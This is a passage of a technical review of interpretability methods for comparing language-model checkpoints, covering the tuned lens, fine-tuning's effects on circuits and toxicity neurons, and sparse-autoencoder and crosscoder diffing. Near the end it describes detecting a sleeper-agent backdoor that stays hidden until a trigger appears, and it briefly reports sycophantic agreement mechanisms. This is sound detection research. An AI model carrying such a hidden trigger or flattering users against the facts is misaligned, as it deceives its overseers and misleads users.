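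nnsight works with PyTorch models in general and keeps each model's own names for its parts. This makes it more flexible than TransformerLens, but an experiment written for one architecture may need changes for another. TransformerLens has uniform names and built-in weight processing, which are convenient for comparing many small models. The two have become more alike since TransformerLens began to wrap the original Hugging Face code. For comparing checkpoints, the main restriction of NDIF is that remote experiments work only on models it hosts. A researcher with a private fine-tuned model, or with an intermediate checkpoint that NDIF doesn't offer, still has to find the hardware to run it.

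## The tuned lens and later corrections, from 2023

The logit lens is often the quickest way to find a layer worth patching, but it works only when earlier layers already represent information in the form the unembedding decodes. This is nearly true of GPT-2 but not of GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues therefore built the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer and applies it before the model's own unembedding.

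### Coordinates that change with depth

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured how much layers differ by comparing their covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of entries in the residual stream varies together. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions that first stand out in layer 4 had such high variance that they dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the number of layers between them grew. The final layer, which is the only one the unembedding is trained to decode, often differed sharply from the layers just before it.

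The tuned lens corrects for this with an affine map, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the last layer. The vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add on every prompt. The logit lens sets b_ℓ to zero.

A two-dimensional example without normalisation shows what both parts do. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome". A middle layer uses coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, so it stores "Paris" as (0, 2), and the later layers add (1, 0) for every prompt. The logit lens gives "Rome" a logit of 2 and "Paris" 0, so its top prediction is wrong. A translator rotates the vector back to (2, 0) and adds b = (1, 0) to get (3, 0), which gives "Paris" a logit of 3 and "Rome" 0.

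### Training the translators

The model's own weights stay frozen. For each layer, training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average of

D_KL(p_final ‖ p_ℓ)

over a large amount of text, where p_final is the model's actual output. If the model gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1 and the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Each translator starts as the identity, so before any training the tuned lens is the logit lens.

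A lens trained to predict the true next token could learn to extract facts from the activations that the model never uses in its predictions. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output instead, so predicting the correct token where the model is wrong does not reduce its loss.

Keeping the model's unembedding also makes the lens smaller. In the GPT-2 model that nostalgebraist studied, each layer's translator matrix has about 2.6 million numbers, while a new unembedding would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings took longer to train and often did worse. Their code could train a full set of translators in under an hour on eight graphics processors.

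In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity curves varied less between independently trained models. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens to choose between. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens had far less bias than the logit lens. On BLOOM, the tuned lens also helped when the readout kept the final transformer layer, the earlier remedy for GPT-Neo, so the two fixes have different effects.

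The released tuned lenses, which many later studies downloaded, may be much worse than the method allows. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes them as severely undertrained, and that training with a different optimiser, Muon, gave much lower divergence. Results can also depend on the choice of lens. In the same study, tuned lenses showed a small link between the layer at which a model settles on a word and the time people take to read it, but the logit lens did not.

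### Does the model use what the lens uses?

The main objection to a trained lens is that it may predict the output from correlated information. Suppose a middle layer encodes that the text is a French recipe. The translator can learn that such text often continues with "de" and predict it, even if the model only computes that word ten layers later from other information. A low divergence therefore doesn't show that the layer already holds the prediction.

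Belrose and colleagues tested the objection with causal basis extraction, a way of finding the directions that most affect a function's output. They define the influence of a direction v on a function f, such as the tuned lens, as

σ(v; f) = average of D_KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

Erasing v means setting the activation's component along v to its average over the dataset rather than to zero. If that component is close to 10 on every prompt, it carries no information about the prompt, but setting it to zero could still do a lot of damage.

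The procedure searches for the direction with the largest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers then erased each direction from the model's residual stream at the same layer, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. None of the directions with a large influence on the lens had only a small influence on the model.

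A second test checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the part of the activation along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another, randomly chosen text. At every layer, the two outputs moved in more similar directions with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, and the similarity was greater in later layers.

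This disposes of the crudest version of the objection, in which the lens depends on information that the model ignores. A subtler version survives, because the final output can respond to a direction through any later layer. Erasing "French recipe" would change both the lens's prediction and the model's, although the model had not yet arrived at "de" in the layer under study. So the experiments support the claim that the tuned lens reads information the model goes on to use. They are much weaker evidence that the model has already formed the prediction at that layer. (The Jacobian lens, from 2026, builds its map from derivatives of the model's later layers instead of from a fit to its outputs.)

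In one of the tuned lens paper's applications, prompts contained examples with wrong labels, which models tend to copy. For three BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, the lens was more accurate at an intermediate layer than the model's final output, so it doesn't just reproduce that output. Perhaps the model computes the right answer and later layers override it. But the lens's translators were trained on ordinary text, where information about the right answer and the model's output usually go together, and they may have carried this association over to prompts where it fails. Patching the intermediate layer would test the override explanation better than improving the lens would.

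A lens can also miss information that affects the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether function vectors, which are compact task representations, contain the answer in rotated coordinates that a tuned lens could decode. On four of six models, the tuned lens made the readings slightly worse. The largest improvement, on a Mistral base model, raised the share of relevant tokens from 3.4% to 5.3%. But the study judged its translators by squared error on the activations rather than KL divergence from the model's output, so it didn't test exactly the original method.

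### Late learning and late layers

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to relate when a model learns an example to how many layers it needs to process it. They defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. The iteration learned is the earliest training step after which the top answer stays fixed. Baldock and colleagues had found in 2021 that the two measures are correlated in image classifiers.

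The researchers ran 143 checkpoints of Pythia 12B on multiple-choice tasks to find the training iteration at which the model learned each example. They then computed each example's prediction depth from the final checkpoint. Predictions for examples that took longer to learn tended to settle in later layers on all 11 tasks they report, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 and a median of 0.53. The logit lens gave a lower correlation than the tuned lens on eight of the tasks and a negative one on two, including −0.34 on a task of spotting duplicate questions.

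An example counts as "learned" here once the model's answer stops changing, even if that answer is wrong. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four options, the final model got 21% right, which is below chance, and the correlation was still 0.50. The result therefore concerns how quickly the model settles on an answer. Harder examples could take longer to settle both over training and through the layers, without either process affecting the other. Since the lens readings come from a single checkpoint, they also can't show whether the model settles on an example at earlier layers as training goes on. That would require lens readings at several checkpoints.

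### One lens or several?

A researcher who compares checkpoints can fit a new tuned lens to each or fit one and hold it fixed. A refitted lens measures how much of the checkpoint's own final prediction an affine map can recover from a layer. A fixed lens measures whether the layer still holds that information in the old coordinates. The same change can look quite different in the two:

| Change between checkpoints | Fixed translator | Refitted translator |
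|---|---|---|
| The layer's coordinates rotate and later layers adjust | Error rises | Little change |
| A constant vector moves from a later layer to an earlier one | Error rises in between | Little change |
| The layer gains information about the final prediction | Error falls only if the old coordinates fit | Error falls |

If the fixed lens fails but the refitted one succeeds, the representation has moved, just as it has when an old probe fails and a new one works. If both lenses get worse, the layer may hold less information about the output, or may hold it in a form that no affine map can recover.

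A less obvious problem with refitting is that the lens's target changes too. Very early in pretraining, a model predicts little more than how common each token is. A translator can match that with b_ℓ alone, ignoring the activation, so a low divergence at such a checkpoint is almost no evidence about the layer. Fitting a second lens with only the constant b_ℓ would show how much the activation contributes. Fitting two lenses to the same checkpoint on different samples of text would also help, since undertrained lenses could differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

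Belrose and colleagues tried a fixed translator on one pair of models, LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They combined the translators from LLaMA's lens with Vicuna's own unembedding and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. They found no significant difference on chat data. On RedPajama, a reproduction of LLaMA's pretraining data, the lens with LLaMA's translators was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the lens trained on Vicuna.

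They conclude that fine-tuning minimally affects the representations the lens uses, and that practitioners rarely need to train a new one. That seems too general a conclusion to draw from one pair of models. At roughly four bytes per token, the 0.3 bits per byte at the worst layer is more than 1 bit per token, which could matter in a study of small changes. An average over a corpus can also hide a large change on a few prompts, which is often what narrow fine-tuning is meant to produce. Tsatsos's probes also kept working after fine-tuning, whereas Dingeto's failed on small models still in training, so a fixed lens is probably safer between a base model and its chat version than between distant pretraining checkpoints.

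### Before and after reasoning training

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, so a lens can show whether the answer is readable in the activations before it appears in the text. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens at the end of each step. They counted a model as committed when the probability of the correct answer token exceeded 0.3, then checked whether the text so far had stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average across nine models and seven benchmarks.

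To study the effect of reasoning training, Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of the same size and architecture:

| Size | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.724 | 0.719 | −0.005 |
| 14 billion | 0.501 | 0.557 | +0.056 |
| 32 billion | 0.663 | 0.557 | −0.106 |

There is no consistent effect on agreement. Most of the drop at 32 billion parameters comes from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and without it the change is −0.012. The mix of mismatch types changed more. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, steps where the lens reading had stopped changing while the text continued fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of detected mismatches, while confident conflicts between the reading and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

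The Qwen2.5 models in these pairs are not the exact models DeepSeek started from. They are instruction-tuned, whereas DeepSeek started from base models, using one specialised in mathematics for the 7-billion-parameter version. The differences within each pair therefore include the effects of Qwen's instruction tuning as well as DeepSeek's distillation.

Li and colleagues checked their readings against two other methods. One of them, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a separate prompt and lets a model continue from it. It agreed with the logit lens on about 75% of 8,864 steps. In nearly all the others, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. It is hard to know which was right, because a misleading Patchscopes result can come from the source model, the target model or the inspection prompt, as Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses*. If the logit lens missed answers,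 some of the reported mismatches are false, because a step also counts as a mismatch when the text has given the answer and the lens shows nothing.

Tuned-lens probes agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This agreement is limited evidence that the readings are correct, because both methods decode the same vector with a nearly linear map and so probably make some of the same errors. Two yes-or-no labels also often agree by chance when one answer is much more common. The comparison covered only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while the largest shift was at 32 billion.

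To test for a causal effect, the researchers subtracted the answer token's direction from the activations. In the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, this switched up to 55% of answers on a planning benchmark between right and wrong, compared with up to 30% in its Qwen2.5 counterpart. Each test used only 20 questions, and the intervention was often much stronger than erasing the direction. At the highest setting, it subtracted ten times the component along that direction, leaving −9 times the original, and some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word. The direction evidently affects the output, but this doesn't establish that the model had already selected its answer at that step.

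One example from the paper shows the limits of what the lens measures. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model derived a lower bound of 16 in one step, while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, where the text stated the minimum. The lens was tracking the answer token, not the earlier working that produced it.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

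Another correction needs no training at all. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, runs two closely matched prompts, subtracts one residual-stream vector from the other at the same layer and position, and applies the unembedding to the difference:

Δlogits = W_U · (h₁ − h₂)

In the middle layers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the logit lens gave much the same function words, such as "not" and "more", for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". The difference between the two prompts gave "delicious" and "flavor" in one direction and "grooming" in the other.

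Subtraction removes any constant that both prompts share, as b_ℓ does in the tuned lens, but it doesn't undo a rotation. If a layer uses rotated coordinates, the difference between two of its vectors is also rotated, and the unembedding will assign it the wrong tokens.

That may be part of why the tokens are so unstable. Tuomi applied four contrasts, such as "hot" against "cold", to five Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random initialisation. The average overlap between two models' top-ten lists, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in both lists, was 0.08. One shared token would give 0.05, and two would give 0.11. Yet when Tuomi compared words chosen to represent each side of the contrast, the difference favoured the correct side in all 20 combinations of model and contrast.

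So the five networks represent the same distinction, but which tokens rank highest in each is largely accidental. A new set of top tokens after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of a new computation. It would be safer to choose the test words in advance and track the margin between the two sides of the distinction. Tuomi proposes doing this across checkpoints to find when a distinction first becomes visible in the vocabulary, but has not yet done so. Two checkpoints of one run share an initialisation, so their top tokens should overlap more than those of separate runs, but how much more is unknown.

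A distinction could also become visible some time after the model learns it. At the word "dog", the contrast between "hot dog" and "cold dog" put no food word among the top ten tokens in Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a probe trained on other food and animal nouns classified both phrases correctly in both models, with at least 99% confidence. Averaging the contrast over five comparison phrases, such as "angry dog" and "pet dog", raised the highest-ranked food word from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia but only from 60 to 20 in Qwen. Tuomi selected the published examples from several hundred readings and judged by eye whether the tokens made sense, so the examples show what the method can find but not how often it works.

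## What fine-tuning does to existing mechanisms, 2023–2025

The tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, which suggests that fine-tuning left most of the model's representations in place. This result doesn't show what happened to the mechanisms that use those representations. Fine-tuning might build a new mechanism, strengthen an old one, or leave an old one intact but stop it from affecting the output. The last possibility matters most for safety training, because a suppressed ability may come back.

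### Wrappers in small models

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mostly with small models whose abilities they had chosen, because nobody has a complete list of what a large language model could do before fine-tuning. They built some with Tracr, a program that turns a written algorithm into transformer weights. Others were GPT-style models that they trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

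In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, pretraining taught a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and fine-tuning taught it to count b. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count the a's as before and add 1. On a string with four a's and two b's, this shortcut gives 5 instead of 2. They call such a small transformation of an old ability a wrapper. If f is the old computation and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)) for an input x.

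Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining tended to learn the shortcut. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned at a low learning rate restored their ability to count a's and made them worse at counting b's. Probes could still read the number of a's from the activations.

The researchers then retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A control model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

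The same group also trained models to write simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them not to include plot twists. Two of the six fine-tuned versions wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, those two reached 56% and 44%, and the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, the two were at 69% and 81%, and the control was at 44%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, and the early gaps could be chance. The loss curves are better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

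The result depends on fine-tuning with a low learning rate. Jain and colleagues used rates of a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining average. At the higher rate, probes recovered less of the information about a's from models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore often produces wrappers, but higher learning rates can alter the ability underneath.

### Entity tracking in LLaMA

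Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared the original LLaMA-7B with three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna, trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained only on arithmetic. Goat used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, while FLoat's training updated the weights directly. The researchers told each model which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what one of the boxes contained. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%.

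The researchers found the circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. After pruning, the circuit had 72 attention heads in four groups. It mainly tracks the position of the object in the list. One group seems to collect information about the structure of the text, a second detects the position of the correct object, and a third carries that position to the end of the prompt. The fourth attends to the object at that position and copies it. If the apple is in the third box listed, the circuit passes on something like "third", and the last group retrieves "apple".

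The researchers then replaced the output of every other attention head with its average, so that only these 72 heads could respond to the prompt:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | LLaMA's 72 heads only | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, direct updates | 82% | 72% | 88% |

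Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The original circuit therefore survived fine-tuning and improved, but in Goat it accounted for only 7 of the 16 percentage points gained. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones.

Prakash and colleagues also ran the same prompt through two models and copied head outputs from one into the other. Copying the outputs of the last group of heads from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA raised LLaMA's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. LLaMA could evidently use these outputs unchanged, so fine-tuning can't have rotated the relevant representations very far.

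The study covers one task and one base model. It also left all the MLPs in place, so "the same circuit" here means the same attention heads. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) looked at the connections between components instead, and described the result of fine-tuning as a new circuit. Connections appeared or disappeared mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning keeps most of the components but changes which ones feed into which. The 2025 method may exaggerate the change, because it kept only the top 5% of connections before and after training, so a connection that moved just above the cut-off counted as new.

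### How preference training reduces toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied training meant to suppress a behaviour in a real language model, which neither of the studies above did. They trained GPT-2 medium, already an old model by then, to avoid toxic language, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations.

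They started from the MLP layers, whose output is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i · v_i, with m_i = GELU(k_i · x)

Here k_i is neuron i's key, m_i is its activation, and v_i is the value vector it adds to the residual stream. GELU, the non-linear function, leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with 4,096 of these neurons.

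Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer that separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. To see which tokens these vectors promote, they multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix, in effect applying the logit lens to weights instead of activations. The top tokens for the strongest vectors were mostly swear words, insults and sexual terms. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of the vectors from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

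DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Yet every weight vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version, and the toxic value vectors still promoted the same words. The toxic neurons activated less because the residual stream had shifted and matched their keys less well. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to small changes in many earlier MLP neurons. When they made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score rose back to 0.458, so DPO had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

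This last experiment shows that these neurons can produce toxic text when strongly activated, but not that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by quieting them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons to their average activations after DPO. If quieting these neurons were the main mechanism, this should reduce toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

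| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier ones because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers. The original explanation fits best in the model Lee and colleagues studied, but even there it accounts for less than a quarter of the effect. With a stricter definition, which counted only neurons whose top tokens included toxic words, the share ranged from 0.4% to 19.7%.

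Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small changes in a very large number of neurons. Neurons fall into four groups, depending on whether their value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation before DPO was positive or negative. DPO tended to lower activations where the vector points towards toxicity and raise them where it points away. Patching all the neurons that had reduced toxicity, across the four groups, reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and more than 100% in the other two models.

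Together, these groups include every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity, which is 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, so they aren't compact mechanisms. The remaining neurons moved towards toxicity and cancelled part of the gain. Patching left those neurons out, which probably explains why it sometimes did better than DPO itself. Yang and colleagues also measured toxicity along a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could count as toxic on one and anti-toxic on another.

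The later work accepts two of the 2024 findings, that DPO barely changes the weights and that its effect is spread across many of them. It rejects the idea that reduced activity in a few neurons explains most of the result.

### Why small weight changes can have large effects

Such small changes can matter because of how they add up in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that many value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the stream's overall shift. Most of the corresponding neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation. This flips the sign of the change, so it pushes the stream in the direction of the overall shift.

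In an invented example, an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1, and training moves its value vector by −0.0005 along some direction. The neuron then adds −0.1 × −0.0005 = 0.00005 to the residual stream along that direction. If all 40,960 neurons in ten layers of GPT-2 medium changed this way, the stream would move by about 2. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of only about 0.01. Training pushes the changes in a consistent direction, so their effects add up.

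Lowering k · x by 2 can be enough to switch off a neuron in a later layer, even if the neuron's key and value vectors don't change. For example, if k · x falls from 1 to −1, the GELU activation falls from 0.84 to −0.16.

Yang and colleagues found something similar in practice. They changed the activations of 55% of Llama's MLP neurons by 1% each, based on the direction of each neuron's value vector, and toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO. Language quality, measured by overlap with real Wikipedia text, fell from 0.225 to 0.196, but only to 0.221 with DPO.

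A high cosine similarity can also make a change seem smaller than it is. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length. Comparing weights is therefore a poor substitute for running both models on the same prompts.

It is less clear why DPO makes small changes across the model when the fine-tuning in Jain's experiments produced localised wrappers. Lee and colleagues suggest the cause is DPO's penalty for departing from the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and tasks. A fairer test would be to train the same model on the same data with and without the penalty.

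### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied four properties across whole post-training pipelines. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they compared each base model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and a version that had completed all of post-training.

**Knowledge.** To find where the models stored facts, researchers patched activations between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and mapped how far each patch moved the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE". In the Llama family, the maps for the base and post-trained models had correlations of at least 0.979 on all seven datasets, including one with facts taken from the fine-tuning data. However, the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so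 the comparison mostly concerns the strongest locations. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also patched activations between models. Base activations nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model can't use. Prakash and colleagues had successfully patched activations from fine-tuned models into their base model, but they patched the outputs of selected heads instead of the whole residual-stream vector, and their models had much narrower training.

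**Truthfulness.** Du and colleagues defined the truthfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and found that it was very similar before and after post-training. On six datasets, a probe from the Llama base model scored within 4 percentage points of the post-trained models' own probes. Steering the post-trained models' answers with the base model's direction also worked about as well as using their own directions. This fits Laubrock's finding that base models already represent truth.

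**Refusal.** The corresponding direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. The base model's direction had little in common with those of the post-trained models and generally didn't transfer to them. Part of the reason may be that the base model refused only about a fifth of the harmful requests, so the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests may reflect the requests' subject matter more than any decision to refuse.

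Post-trained models are often more confident than their base models, and Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons explain this. These neurons write large vectors that have almost no direct effect on the logits. The vectors raise the divisor in the final normalisation, which makes the model less certain without changing which token ranks first. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But they identified and compared the neurons by their weights. The toxicity work shows that a neuron with unchanged weights can have a very different activation after training, so it would be worth measuring the activations too.

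### Newer models and other training methods

Some of these results have been tested on more models than others. Yang and colleagues repeated the toxicity analysis on three newer models. Du and colleagues confirmed their findings on knowledge and truthfulness in both of their main model families, and for refusal they added Qwen and Gemma models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues tested entity tracking only in LLaMA-7B and its descendants. The most detailed evidence for wrappers still comes from very small models.

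Later studies have mostly found that post-training adjusts mechanisms the model already had. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied how models come to agree with a wrong opinion stated in the prompt, and found that the attention heads responsible were already present in the base model. Post-training strengthened the heads that carry the opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. The ten strongest opinion heads in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the growth because the heads were chosen for being strong after training. Across all the early heads, the fitted slope was 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third.

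The effect of fine-tuning also seems to depend on the training method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to reconstruct reasoning models from their base models by adding steering vectors, derived from the base model, wherever the reasoning model would use a particular kind of step. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered roughly 76% of performance while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. It recovered far less for models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating a stronger model may teach it more new skills. But the low recovery for the imitation-trained models is weaker evidence than the high recovery for the others, because the steering vectors may have missed something the base model could already do.

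*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) used a stricter test that identified the mechanism before training began. The researchers estimated a direction in the starting model that controls whether the model relies on the prompt or on its memory. Intervening on this direction made the starting model rely more on the prompt and also suppressed the gains from later supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the mechanism may have come from earlier post-training instead of pretraining.

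## Comparing models through learned features, from 2024

The studies of entity tracking, toxicity and refusal each started from a behaviour and looked for its mechanism. That works when a researcher already suspects what fine-tuning changed. Since 2024, researchers have also tried model diffing with learned features, which should produce a list of changes, including ones nobody thought to look for. They first need to divide a model's activations into units that they can interpret and match between two models.

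### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Early studies found that many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for comparing models. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explained this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. This works if few of the features are active at once.

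Five features can share two dimensions, for instance, if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. The scheme fails when two features that are two corners apart are active together. Each then gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explainer, gives the example of a network that misreads "dog" and "heart" together as "apple". If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on only about one input in a million, so the error has little effect on the network's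 overall performance.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover the separate features. It turns an activation h into the strengths of many latents, then rebuilds h from them:

f_j = ReLU(e_j · h + b_j)

h̃ = Σ_j f_j · d_j + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, e_j is the direction that latent j reads, and d_j is the direction it writes. A common training loss is

‖h − h̃‖² + μ · Σ_j f_j · ‖d_j‖

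The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on active latents, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each activation from a few of them. Researchers then try to infer what a latent represents from the texts that activate it most.

SAEs trained separately on the same model can learn different dictionaries. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different random seeds and found that only about 30% of the latents were shared. The simplest way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version is to train one SAE on each and compare the dictionaries, but a latent that appears in only one of them is very weak evidence that fine-tuning created it.

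### Switching the model and the data separately

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem with stage-wise diffing, which they described in late 2024. They trained one SAE on the base model, then continued training it under new conditions. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so a researcher can compare its direction before and after.

The SAE has to adapt to two things, a fine-tuned model and the text used to fine-tune it. To separate their effects, Bricken and colleagues switched one at a time, in both orders. This gives four versions of the dictionary:

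| | Ordinary data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

One route, S to D to F, changes the data first, and the other, S to M to F, changes the model first. After each step, the cosine between a latent's old and new directions measures how far it has rotated.

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A latent for the trigger text might turn between S and D just because the original SAE was trained on little such text. S and D both use the base model, so the sleeper training can't cause this change. A latent for the hidden behaviour should turn between D and F, where only the model changes and the data contain the trigger. It might hardly turn between S and M, since ordinary text never triggers the behaviour. They found latents related to the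 sleeper behaviour in this way.

Comparing the two routes also helps show whether a result depends on the order of the switches. It doesn't rule out drift from the extra training, which can turn a latent even if neither the model nor the data changes. Continuing to train S on its original model and data for the same number of steps would show how much turning to expect from extra training alone.

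### One dictionary for both models

Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, proposed the crosscoder in October 2024, which learns a single dictionary from both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested whether the concepts a crosscoder marks as new really are new. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using middle-layer activations on a mixture of web text and conversations.

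For each token, the encoder reads the activations of both models and produces one strength per latent:

f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + b_j)

Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the same strengths:

h̃^base = Σ_j f_j · d_j^base + b^base

h̃^chat = Σ_j f_j · d_j^chat + b^chat

With ε for the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, the loss is

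½‖ε^base‖ + ½‖ε^chat‖ + μ · Σ_j f_j · (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

The separate decoders partly solve the correspondence problem. If fine-tuning rotates a concept, a single latent can still represent it, with a different direction in each model. Most concepts seem to have rotated little between these two versions of Gemma. In the original type of crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions. Only 61% did in a second type, which used a different sparsity rule, so the estimate depends a good deal on the type of crosscoder.

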